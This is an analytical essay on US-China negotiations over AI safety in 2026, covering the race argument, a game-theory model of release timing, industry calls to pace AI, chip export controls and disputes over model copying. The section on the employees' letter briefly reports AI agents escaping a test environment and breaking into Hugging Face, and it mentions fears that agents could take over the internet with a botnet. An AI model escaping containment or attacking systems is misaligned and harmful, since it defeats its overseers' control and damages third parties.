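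A treaty between only two countries would be harder for companies to accept. International civil servants inspect the chemical industry, which still worried that some of them would come from competing countries. In the database used by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, which covers 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, the parties to bilateral agreements inspected each other in 95% of cases. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a Utah plant run by Hercules, a private defence contractor used to government supervision. Under mutual inspection, Anthropic and DeepSeek would have to let officials from a rival country near their most valuable commercial secrets.

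## The race argument and the proposals to slow down

Opponents of an AI agreement with China argue that the United States is in a race and should therefore accept no limits on development. They say that it would lose its lead if it held back, that China would not hold back in return, and that the country that leads in AI will be safer and richer than the one that follows. This argument would rule out inspections, waiting periods and almost any other limit. In 2026 the heads of several leading American developers accepted much of this reasoning but still called for a slower pace.

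### Who makes the race argument

The Trump administration based its AI policy on the race argument. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", it wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* collects similar statements from both parties. Vice President JD Vance worried that Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI if the country paused to work on safety. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that a country that fell behind on AI would fall behind everywhere.

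Bessent, who leads the talks with China, has also made the race argument. On 8 September 2026, twelve days before meeting He Lifeng in New York, he said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

Industry lobbyists have cited the race with China mainly to oppose AI regulation in the United States. They used it to support a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which was unrelated to any agreement with Beijing.

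Anthropic makes its own version of the race argument, in which keeping the American lead would allow the United States to accept limits, whereas Vance treats the lead as a reason to avoid them. Chhabra (2025), who had helped lead the American team in Geneva before he joined the company, told a Senate committee that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. On 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing (The Decoder, 2026), Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 and argued that the United States would be most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it had first defended its lead.

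### How much ground a slowdown would lose

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, gives the fullest estimate of what the United States would lose by slowing down. It starts from the research group Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. The top American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The think tank IFP estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers make up about six and a half months of it through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

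If that is right, Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to learn from each new American model if American developers held it back that long for testing, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power, or on using AI to do AI research, would reduce the lead more because American models would improve more slowly. ChinaTalk expects such limits to erase much of the lead but not all of it. Each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before, so giving up a large share of its chips sets a developer back less than one might think. A Chinese developer that caught up would also have no more advanced model to copy.

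These estimates are rough. The distillation estimate relies on little evidence, such as experiments by DeepSeek. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have since made copying much harder. If they have succeeded, a delay would take less away from Chinese developers, although the American lead should then be growing anyway. Epoch also dates models by their public release. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so the true gap may be longer.

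The race argument is about countries, but the competitor a developer fears most is often in its own country. If OpenAI alone waited six months, DeepSeek might gain little, while Anthropic and Google could take OpenAI's customers. A law binding every American developer would remove much of this competitive pressure without any agreement with China. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that the United States could regulate on its own.

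### Whether Chinese developers would hold back

Chinese developers have shown little wish to slow down. They released 16 models in one month while Amodei was urging restraint, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, which relays a report by Nikkei Asia.

Chinese laboratories may be willing to race at the frontier but less able to do so. Daniel Remler told the Los Angeles Times in May that some heads of leading Chinese laboratories have said they may never catch their American competitors. Since then, the strongest laboratories have found it easier to raise money. NDTV Profit reports that Moonshot AI raised funds at a valuation of about $50 billion and that DeepSeek was close to completing a $12 billion round. Moonshot's valuation is still far below OpenAI's, and money alone does not get a Chinese company the chips that Washington refuses to license.

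Another view is that China is competing mainly on applications. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see several races, including ones in manufacturing and humanoid robots. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) describes the strategy as "fast follow". China would take about ten years to catch up in chipmaking and meanwhile accept models one or two years behind the American ones. It would try to win by being first to put its models into factories, drones and robots. If this is China's plan, changing the pace of American frontier development would not decide whether it succeeds.

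As Remler's doubts suggest, China may be focusing on applications more because it is short of chips than by choice. Matt Sheehan says people in his field ask whether the talk of applications is cover for a secret AGI programme. There is no public evidence of one, but the suspicion makes Chinese assurances harder to accept. A focus on applications also differs from restraint, because a government that does not expect AGI soon has less reason to accept limits on it. Jake Sullivan thinks this is why the Chinese found American fears of losing control "a bit abstract".

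The Center for American Progress bases its hope on the Chinese Communist Party's wish to stay in power. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule, and the Center thinks Beijing probably worries more about a rushed American model than about Chinese companies' models. This is a guess about what Chinese leaders believe, but if it is correct, Beijing could want limits even without trusting Washington.

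### What the lead decides

A seven-month lead matters most if AI systems can soon build their own successors. The leader's models would then improve faster than anyone else's, and the gap might grow until no one could close it. The Los Angeles Times calls this the prevailing theory behind the American race to AGI. Amodei seems to take the possibility seriously, since he warns that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger".

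Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says the danger has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it would last. A slightly better model would not obviously bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. This is a bigger problem for Amodei's position than for Trump's, because Amodei believes that AI may escape control, while Trump calls such fears a hoax.

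Being ahead in AI does not reliably bring higher profits either. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that many users have moved to Chinese models such as Kimi K3 because these models perform well enough and cost much less. American investors could still lose heavily from a slowdown, even if no Chinese company gained. About 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

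Even if the race argument were right, it would only be a reason for one country not to slow down alone. If both countries slowed down together, neither would have to give up its position in the race. But each would be tempted to cheat, and the more it valued the lead, the stronger the temptation would be.

### A game between two developers

Axios describes the AI developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both cooperated than if neither did.

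Suppose developers A and B each have a new model and must decide whether to release it early or wait for more safety tests. The numbers are invented and show how good each result is for each company, with A's number first.

| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases early | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by releasing early. If B releases early, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by releasing early. A therefore does better to release early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

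Now suppose a government penalises early release by 2 points and catches each violation with probability *p*. If B waits, A gets an average of 4 − 2*p* from releasing early, compared with 3 from waiting. If B releases early, A gets an average of 2 − 2*p* from doing the same, compared with 1 from waiting. In both cases waiting is better when 2*p* is greater than 1, so the government has to catch more than half of violations. If it catches three quarters of them, releasing early brings A an average of 2.5 when waiting would bring 3, or 0.5 when waiting would bring 1, and both developers wait.

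A harsher penalty can make up for weaker detection. With a penalty of 4 points, the government would need to catch only a little over a quarter of violations, while a penalty of less than 1 point would fail even if the government caught every violation. The penalty needed also depends on the size of the prize. If the only developer to release early got 10 points instead of 4, it would gain 7 by breaking the rule while the other waited, and a penalty of 2 would not deter it. Someone who believes that the leader in AI wins everything should therefore expect an agreement to hold only if the penalties are very severe.

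The example leaves out that developers face this choice repeatedly. A may wait now because it expects B to retaliate next time if it doesn't, and that can keep both of them waiting without a government. This works less well if a single release might decide the contest. Developers have also sometimes waited without being forced to. Altman says OpenAI has slowed down before, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. For a company worried enough about an accident, waiting may be the better choice.

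### Why each government has to enforce the rule

If one company is American and the other is Chinese, both governments have to impose the penalties. The US government can fine OpenAI or block a release, but it has little power over DeepSeek inside China, and the Chinese government has equally little power over OpenAI.

If both governments sign an agreement to wait but only the United States enforces it, catching three quarters of violations, the American developer does better to wait and the Chinese developer does better to release early. Their payoffs are then 1 and 4, respectively. Vance and Bessent fear this outcome. Each government will want to see the other police its companies before policing its own. An agreement would therefore have to cover enforcement inside each country and give each government a way to check the other's enforcement.

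Critics doubt that anyone could verify an agreement to slow down. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, published in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, argues that AI progress gives off no gas that a satellite could observe, so a deal with China would slow down only the United States. This overstates the difficulty, since model releases are public and large data centres are hard to hide. But a developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, and outsiders would have trouble noticing that. IFP recommends that the two governments use their AI dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance.

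Washington had floated a looser arrangement for September, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Center for American Progress. It would ask American and Chinese developers to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks involving AI. Companies may well share warnings voluntarily, because each can use the others' warnings to protect itself. They get no such benefit from promising to delay model releases, and self-policing would include no penalty for a company that broke that promise.

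### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The letter later had more than 1,300 signatures. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.

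The employees wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI. Because they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, people who disagreed about how soon a slowdown would be necessary could easily sign the letter.

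*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi, reproduces a count showing that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed the letter. The staff numbers come from LinkedIn and are approximate. The signatories were a small minority of employees, but unusually senior. Musk's xAI was the only leading developer missing from the letter.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, so it was less of a revolt against management than it may seem. OpenAI expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and wanted the US government to lead the work, a position that committed the company to very little. Anthropic had gone further in June, becoming the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

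### Amodei's essay and the UN briefing

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should go beyond preparation and slow the improvement of their models now, without halting training. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of badly aligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

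Amodei's plan has three steps. First, developers give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so they can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He says the steps need not happen strictly in this order.

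Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outside evaluators would make it easier for governments to catch a company that broke a rule, but enforcement also requires punishment, which evaluators cannot impose.

On 23 September, the day before Trump and Xi met in Washington, Amodei and Altman briefed the United Nations Security Council. Roytburg reports that Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then work out how to verify each other's commitments and set up a global alert system. Altman also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

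Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave the council a different warning, that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. When his staff tried to defend the company with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked them, and they had to use an open model from China.

### Objections in the United States

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told NBC News that week that he did not think the industry needed a coordinated slowdown, even though Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter. A week earlier, Huang and Altman had claimed that companies would set a safe pace without regulation. That fits poorly with the letter, which OpenAI helped to word and which says that competition stops any one company from slowing down. If that is true, companies can't be relied on to slow down without rules. Huang's company also sells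 chips that customers would need less urgently during a slowdown.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused the companies of self-interest. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from China's state-run Global Times, quoted him in support of its own claim that the companies wanted to preserve their dominance. It pointed out that the companies calling for a slowdown were still buying computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares to the public.

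This view has some merit. Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the testing and verification requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic want. A slowdown that kept everyone in their current positions would also benefit whoever was ahead. Fudan University analysts had already argued that Anthropic's policy proposals help it build credibility and strengthen its market position. But a proposal can serve a company and still be right, and the July letter came from many engineers and researchers as well as executives. A company shows good faith most clearly by accepting a rule that costs it money. Anthropic's six-week delay is a modest example, and its promise to admit evaluators may become a better one.

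Trump's refusal mattered more than any of these objections. On 13 September he said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and the next day he added that slowing down would only help adversaries like China, according to The Straits Times. On the morning of the summit he wrote that the Department of Justice was the guardrail. The companies could still discuss safety among themselves, but the coordination they had asked for needed government support, which Trump had ruled out.

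### Why Beijing rejected the proposal

In the same essay, Amodei called for both an agreement with China and limits on it. He wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", but also urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

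Amodei sees chip restrictions and a slowdown as belonging together. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down. American developers can safely slow down only by about as much as they lead, so chip restrictions that lengthen the lead also give them more time for safety. To Beijing, the same plan looks as if it would hold China back for the sake of American caution, since Chinese developers would stay behind and then have to slow down as well. An American slowdown alone might have appealed to China because it would have helped Chinese developers catch up.

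In an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to the most advanced computing power.

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, responded on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest. He also called for open and inclusive development, according to TRT Haber's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*. Guo did not reject safety talks, and did not discuss whether slowing down would make AI safer.

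State media were harsher. In an editorial, Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused Amodei of wanting to shut China out of global AI governance, according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi, but it came from the newspaper. China Daily compared the American companies' plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, but the same article supported the planned US-China dialogue on AI safety and acknowledged some of the risks Amodei had raised.

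In a magazine article published that weekend, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that some countries restrict others' access to technology in the name of national security. The Insider, summarising The Washington Post, presents this as a comment on Amodei's proposal. But the article appeared within a day or so of the essay, so Chen had probably written it before the essay came out. Although he complained about American restrictions, he also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

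No Chinese developer is known to have officially responded to Amodei. NDTV Profit reports that a DeepSeek engineer who had worked on the company's V4.1 models rejected pacing because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. He may not have spoken for DeepSeek, but the company has a commercial reason to agree with him because it built its following on open-weight models. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in early December Chinese AI experts again rejected the calls for a slowdown, arguing that innovation should continue alongside safety measures.

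### Whether the companies helped or harmed the talks

The talks went ahead despite the essay. Bessent and He met eight days after it appeared, and within two weeks of its publication their governments had announced the dialogue and the incident channel. China Daily's support for the dialogue suggests that Beijing could keep its opinion of Amodei separate from what it wanted from Washington.

There is just as little sign that the essay or the UN briefing helped. The two governments were already working on the incident channel when Amodei proposed a global alert system in New York. Roytburg observes that Xi's remark about keeping AI under human control closely echoed what speakers had told the Security Council a day earlier. But Xi had said much the same in July, when he launched China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

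The companies probably did some harm to the idea of pacing, as distinct from the talks. The Center for American Progress had hoped that the September session would agree on what counts as a genuine security threat and start a working group on pacing that included companies. Neither government announced either step. Bessent had ruled out a pause before the essay appeared, so Amodei did not cause the American refusal. But he made it easy for the Chinese side to dismiss a slowdown as another attempt at containment. Leaving out the passages on chips would not have helped much, because Beijing knew that Anthropic had been asking for tighter controls since at least 2025.

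China's state broadcaster, CCTV, had attacked Anthropic in a post around the start of September, before the essay. In the post, CCTV gave two conditions for talks on AI, which many observers took to be the government's own: the two countries should distinguish security threats from technological competition, and the United States should first prove that its rules bind American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition, since Washington has restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. However, the federal framework for new models is voluntary and secret, so Chinese officials cannot see how strict it is.

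On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, about American law. He proposed independent testing, government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. He still rejects a full pause, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes his reason: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The Chinese government therefore has no reason to like this essay better than the first. But if Congress passed such a law, American developers would face penalties under public rules, and American negotiators would have a much better answer to CCTV's second condition.

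## Chip sales and model copying as bargaining issues

Amodei's passages on chips gave Beijing an easy reason to dismiss his proposed slowdown, but the dispute over chips is older than the safety talks. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a year before Biden and Xi discussed AI in Woodside. A second dispute, over accusations that Chinese companies copied American models, became serious in 2026. Both are hard to keep out of safety talks because chips and copying help determine who can build the most dangerous models. Companies in both countries also have a lot of money at stake.

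### How the chip controls work

An American company selling a controlled chip abroad needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. Until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the requirement applied to sales to about 40 countries, and to any company with its headquarters in China or another restricted country, wherever it took delivery. Separate controls on the machines that make chips may matter more in the long run, because a country that can make good chips does not need to buy them.

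Chips below the export-control limit need no licence, so Nvidia designed one, the H20, for Chinese customers. The US government can extend the controls to such chips, as it did with the H20 in April 2025.

The rules covered the sale of chips but did little to restrict who used them. A Chinese company could not buy Nvidia's best chips for a data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent time on chips that someone else had installed there. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an IFP estimate that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Some chips also reach China illegally. The Business Times' *The tough AI questions looming over the Trump-Xi summit* reports that American prosecutors have pursued several major smuggling investigations.

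### From Geneva to New York

The Chinese delegates in Geneva probably raised US export controls on chips to bargain as well as to complain. Former Biden officials cited in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) say that the Chinese tied progress on AI safety to the removal of the controls. Washington had tightened them seven months earlier, and Beijing saw them as an attack on China's technological and economic rise. A US request for restraint on AI would therefore have looked to Beijing like another restriction.

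The Chinese delegates also thought the danger was remote, so they had little to lose by demanding something in return for what the Americans wanted. This account of their motives comes mostly from the American side.

Greer said that export controls had not come up in the September 2026 discussion of AI in New York. He later told CNBC that the American side had also excluded all controls "that are national security issues" from that week's trade talks. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the exclusion covered both AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subjects Beijing had most consistently wanted to discuss.

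Greer's national security reason doesn't explain much, because the talks did cover another national security subject. According to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, Bessent said the proposed incident channel would be for national security incidents. Paul Triolo gave The Korea Times a more practical explanation. He said powerful groups in Washington want tighter controls, powerful groups in Beijing want self-reliance, and neither government can risk being seen making a concession.

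Beijing also had less need to press the issue of chips, which helped Washington keep them out of the talks. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks China has become more confident about making its own chips, and the research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry listed eight results of the Washington summit without its usual complaint about American technology restrictions.

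### The rule of 16 November

Eight weeks later, on the day Trump left for Asia, BIS issued a rule aimed mainly at rented computing power. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, writes that it took effect immediately. Legal 500 instead gives the effective date as the day of official publication, expected on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

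*Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, summarises the rule. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another restricted country. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Twelve million units is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the rule covers almost any Chinese customer training a large model. If a data centre will not provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too.

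China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" in Xinhua's report of the same day (2026). Neither is reported to have threatened the AI dialogue.

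Katten adds that, according to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI talks, and six days earlier he had been looking forward to exchanging best practices with China. Washington kept chips and safety separate on the agenda, although the Treasury worked on both. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the controls would tighten whether or not they cooperated on safety.

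### Chips for safety

The two governments could also negotiate over both subjects together. In a "chips for safety" deal, Washington would ease its controls on advanced chips and Beijing would commit to stronger safety measures in return. The Chinese delegates in Geneva asked for something close to this.

The case for such a deal is that each government has something the other wants. Chips would give Beijing a reason to accept inspections or waiting periods that it regards as a trap, and they would give Washington a way to punish cheating. For example, Washington could promise 750,000 chips in ten equal deliveries, each dependent on a successful inspection. If China broke the agreement after the third delivery, it would lose the remaining 525,000 chips.

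But it would keep 225,000 chips, which Washington cannot recall and which would make Chinese models more capable and so potentially more dangerous. Anthropic and others who see the American lead as a condition for safety would object to this most.

Singer thinks the United States should reject any chips-for-safety deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. He doesn't give detailed reasons, but his wider argument that managing the most extreme risks is in both countries' interest suggests one. If he is right, Beijing should be willing to manage those risks without getting chips in return, and offering chips would encourage it to withhold cooperation next time.

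Past negotiations are another reason for caution. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind. Its examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cyber negotiations with Obama, which Washington later thought had disadvantaged American companies.

It is also unclear how much Beijing would concede in exchange for chips. Stan reports that Washington allowed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. By July a US trade official said that very few had shipped, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. The Korea Times reports that Beijing has since let a small number of companies buy limited quantities. A government that turns these chips away is unlikely to accept inspections to get more of them. It would probably want Nvidia's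 best chips and the machines to make its own, which Washington is least willing to sell.

Rented computing would suit a deal better than chip sales, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer that breaks the rules. The November rule restricts such rentals but allows licences case by case. Washington could therefore offer licences in a later deal, whether or not it intended the rule for that purpose.

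### Nvidia and its opponents

Nvidia would gain more than almost any other company from looser export controls. In May 2025 its CEO, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure that had spurred on his Chinese competitors, and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% since the start of Biden's presidency, according to TRT Global's *Kontrol ekspor AS atas chip AI ke China adalah 'kegagalan'*. Liberal.gr's *Γερουσιαστές των ΗΠΑ προειδοποιούν τον CEO της Nvidia για το επικείμενο ταξίδι* reports that he estimated the April 2025 restrictions could cost Nvidia $15 billion in revenue.

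Huang later said that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. TrendForce's less dramatic figures put the share of all foreign suppliers in China's AI server market at 34% in 2025 and 21% in 2026. Nvidia has had losses even on chips it was allowed to sell, including a $400 million charge in the first half of 2026 for unsold H200s.

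Huang's access to policymakers is clearly unusual, though there is no good measure of Nvidia's share of such access. He told Congress in December 2026 that he had regularly deleted his messages, including those with Trump. He also said that the White House had asked Nvidia for a donation to Trump's ballroom, reportedly $25 million, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

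This access probably helped Nvidia in July 2025, when Huang met Trump and got permission to resume H20 sales. Dagens Næringsliv's *Nvidia-sjefen erstatter Musk som Kinas brobygger til USA* reports that he was in Beijing within days, and values the Chinese market at $17 billion for Nvidia. But an American licence was not enough to sell chips that Beijing did not want its companies to buy, and Huang's lobbying did not get chips onto the agenda of the AI talks.

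The lobbying may also have affected the talks indirectly. Washington banned the H20 on national security grounds, allowed it again three months later, and then licensed the stronger H200. These reversals made it easier for Beijing to believe that the controls were negotiable, and harder for American officials to present them as a fixed matter of security.

Huang argues that selling chips to China serves the United States because Chinese developers will then build on American technology. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips that its developers come to depend on American technology. The argument is serious because a dependent customer has something to lose in a dispute, but it has weakened as Chinese companies switch to domestic chips.

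Anthropic argues for tighter controls on chip exports. This also suits its business, because it competes with Chinese developers and sells no chips. But politicians without that commercial interest also support tighter controls. Before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, travelled to China in July 2025, the senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to him that advanced AI hardware could speed up the modernisation of China's armed forces. The House of Representatives has since passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access to chips.

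### Huang's resignation

Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, a week before the Shenzhen meeting. Two weeks before he resigned, The New York Times had reported that US intelligence officials suspected a Chinese businesswoman close to him of gathering information for Beijing. China rejected the allegation, and Reuters could not verify it, according to *How Jensen Huang fell* (2026). The US attorney general said the Justice Department had not determined whether she was a spy.

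Megaspeed, the Singapore company she used to lead, is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang does not believe he gave her sensitive information and says Megaspeed did not divert chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days after he resigned. Trump had lobbied for his return, though Huang denies that the president pressured the board.

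The scandal matters to the talks mainly because it may be connected to the November rule, which came four days after the resignation. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, a Bloomberg report, calls Huang the industry's most prominent opponent of the controls and says Beijing had been bracing for tougher ones since his downfall. But four days is too short to write such a detailed rule, and the Commerce Department had been studying ways to restrict remote access since at least September. His fall may have affected the timing, or removed the person most likely to talk Trump out of the rule.

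It may also discourage other executives from acting as go-betweens. In 2025 Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described Huang as Beijing's favourite connection to the United States, and said that Chinese leaders saw executives as a counterweight to the hawks in Washington. An executive considering that role can now expect questions from Congress about every Chinese contact.

### The dispute over copied models

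American developers and officials also want to stop Chinese companies from learning from American models through distillation. Developers commonly distil their own models, so the dispute is about distilling another company's models without permission.

In 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies, citing US national security, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Such a block makes copying harder, but a company can still try to get access through intermediaries. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of distillation and said the copying strips out the models' safeguards, which makes it a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

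The accusations became more specific in July, after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model almost as good as its leading American rivals. American officials accused the company of improperly using Anthropic's models, obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using the chips remotely through Thailand. The Business Times reports that Washington has accused about half a dozen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba's AI unit, of distillation. Beijing calls the accusations groundless and has promised to retaliate if Washington targets Chinese AI companies. Moonshot had not answered the allegations about its chips by September.

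This dispute would be difficult to settle. The Business Times points out that the two countries would have to agree on what counts as improper distillation and on how to gather and confirm evidence. American companies probably hold most of the evidence, in their records of who used their models and how. An agreement would therefore need their help, but because they are also making the complaint, Chinese officials would have good reason to want someone else to check the records.

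Chinese developers also fear that Washington may go beyond accusations and restrict Chinese open-weight models, a source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia, according to Business Standard. A ban would hurt companies that have followed the rules along with any that have not.

The US government has also restricted foreign use of American models, though only briefly on a large scale. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from using Anthropic's Fable 5. It has since lifted the order, and there is no sign that it intended the order as a move in its talks with China. But the order showed that the government can restrict access to a model much as it restricts chip sales. It could in theory offer such access in a negotiation, although few people in Washington would support the idea.

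### Whether commerce blocks agreement

Two common claims are that linking commerce and safety blocks agreement, and that commercial ties give both governments a reason to keep talking. The order of events is a rough test of each.

| Date | Commercial dispute | Safety talks |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Chinese delegates tie safety to the removal of chip controls | Geneva meeting ends without an agreement |
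| November 2024 | Chip controls remain in force | Biden and Xi make their statement on nuclear weapons in Lima |
| April–May 2026 | White House accuses Chinese actors of copying models | Trump and Xi agree to hold a dialogue |
| September 2026 | Washington keeps chip controls out of the talks | The two governments announce the dialogue and the incident channel |
| November 2026 | Washington restricts rented computing | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen but agree on no definite guardrail |

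The contrast between Geneva and New York supports the first claim. Lima and the events of spring 2026 suggest that the two governments can reach agreement despite a commercial dispute. Such a dispute may prevent agreement only when one government makes progress on safety conditional on a trade concession.

This is still weak evidence. Between Geneva and New York, Anthropic announced Mythos, the United States changed presidents and China became less dependent on American chips, and any of these could explain the better result. Governments that want an agreement also tend to set awkward subjects aside, so leaving out chips may have been a sign that both were ready to agree on something. They also didn't agree on much. Beijing may be willing to accept a dialogue without getting anything in return, but want chips in exchange for any real limit on its developers. Washington has never offered that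 trade, so there is no way to tell from the record.

### Whether commerce keeps the talks going

Commercial ties seem to have kept the two governments meeting. The same officials lead the trade and AI talks, and the trade truce has deadlines that force them to meet again. In September Triolo predicted that Beijing would answer any new chip controls by tightening its own controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. Yet two days after the November rule, Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. According to The Straits Times, China's official summary of their meeting the next day did not mention the chip restrictions.

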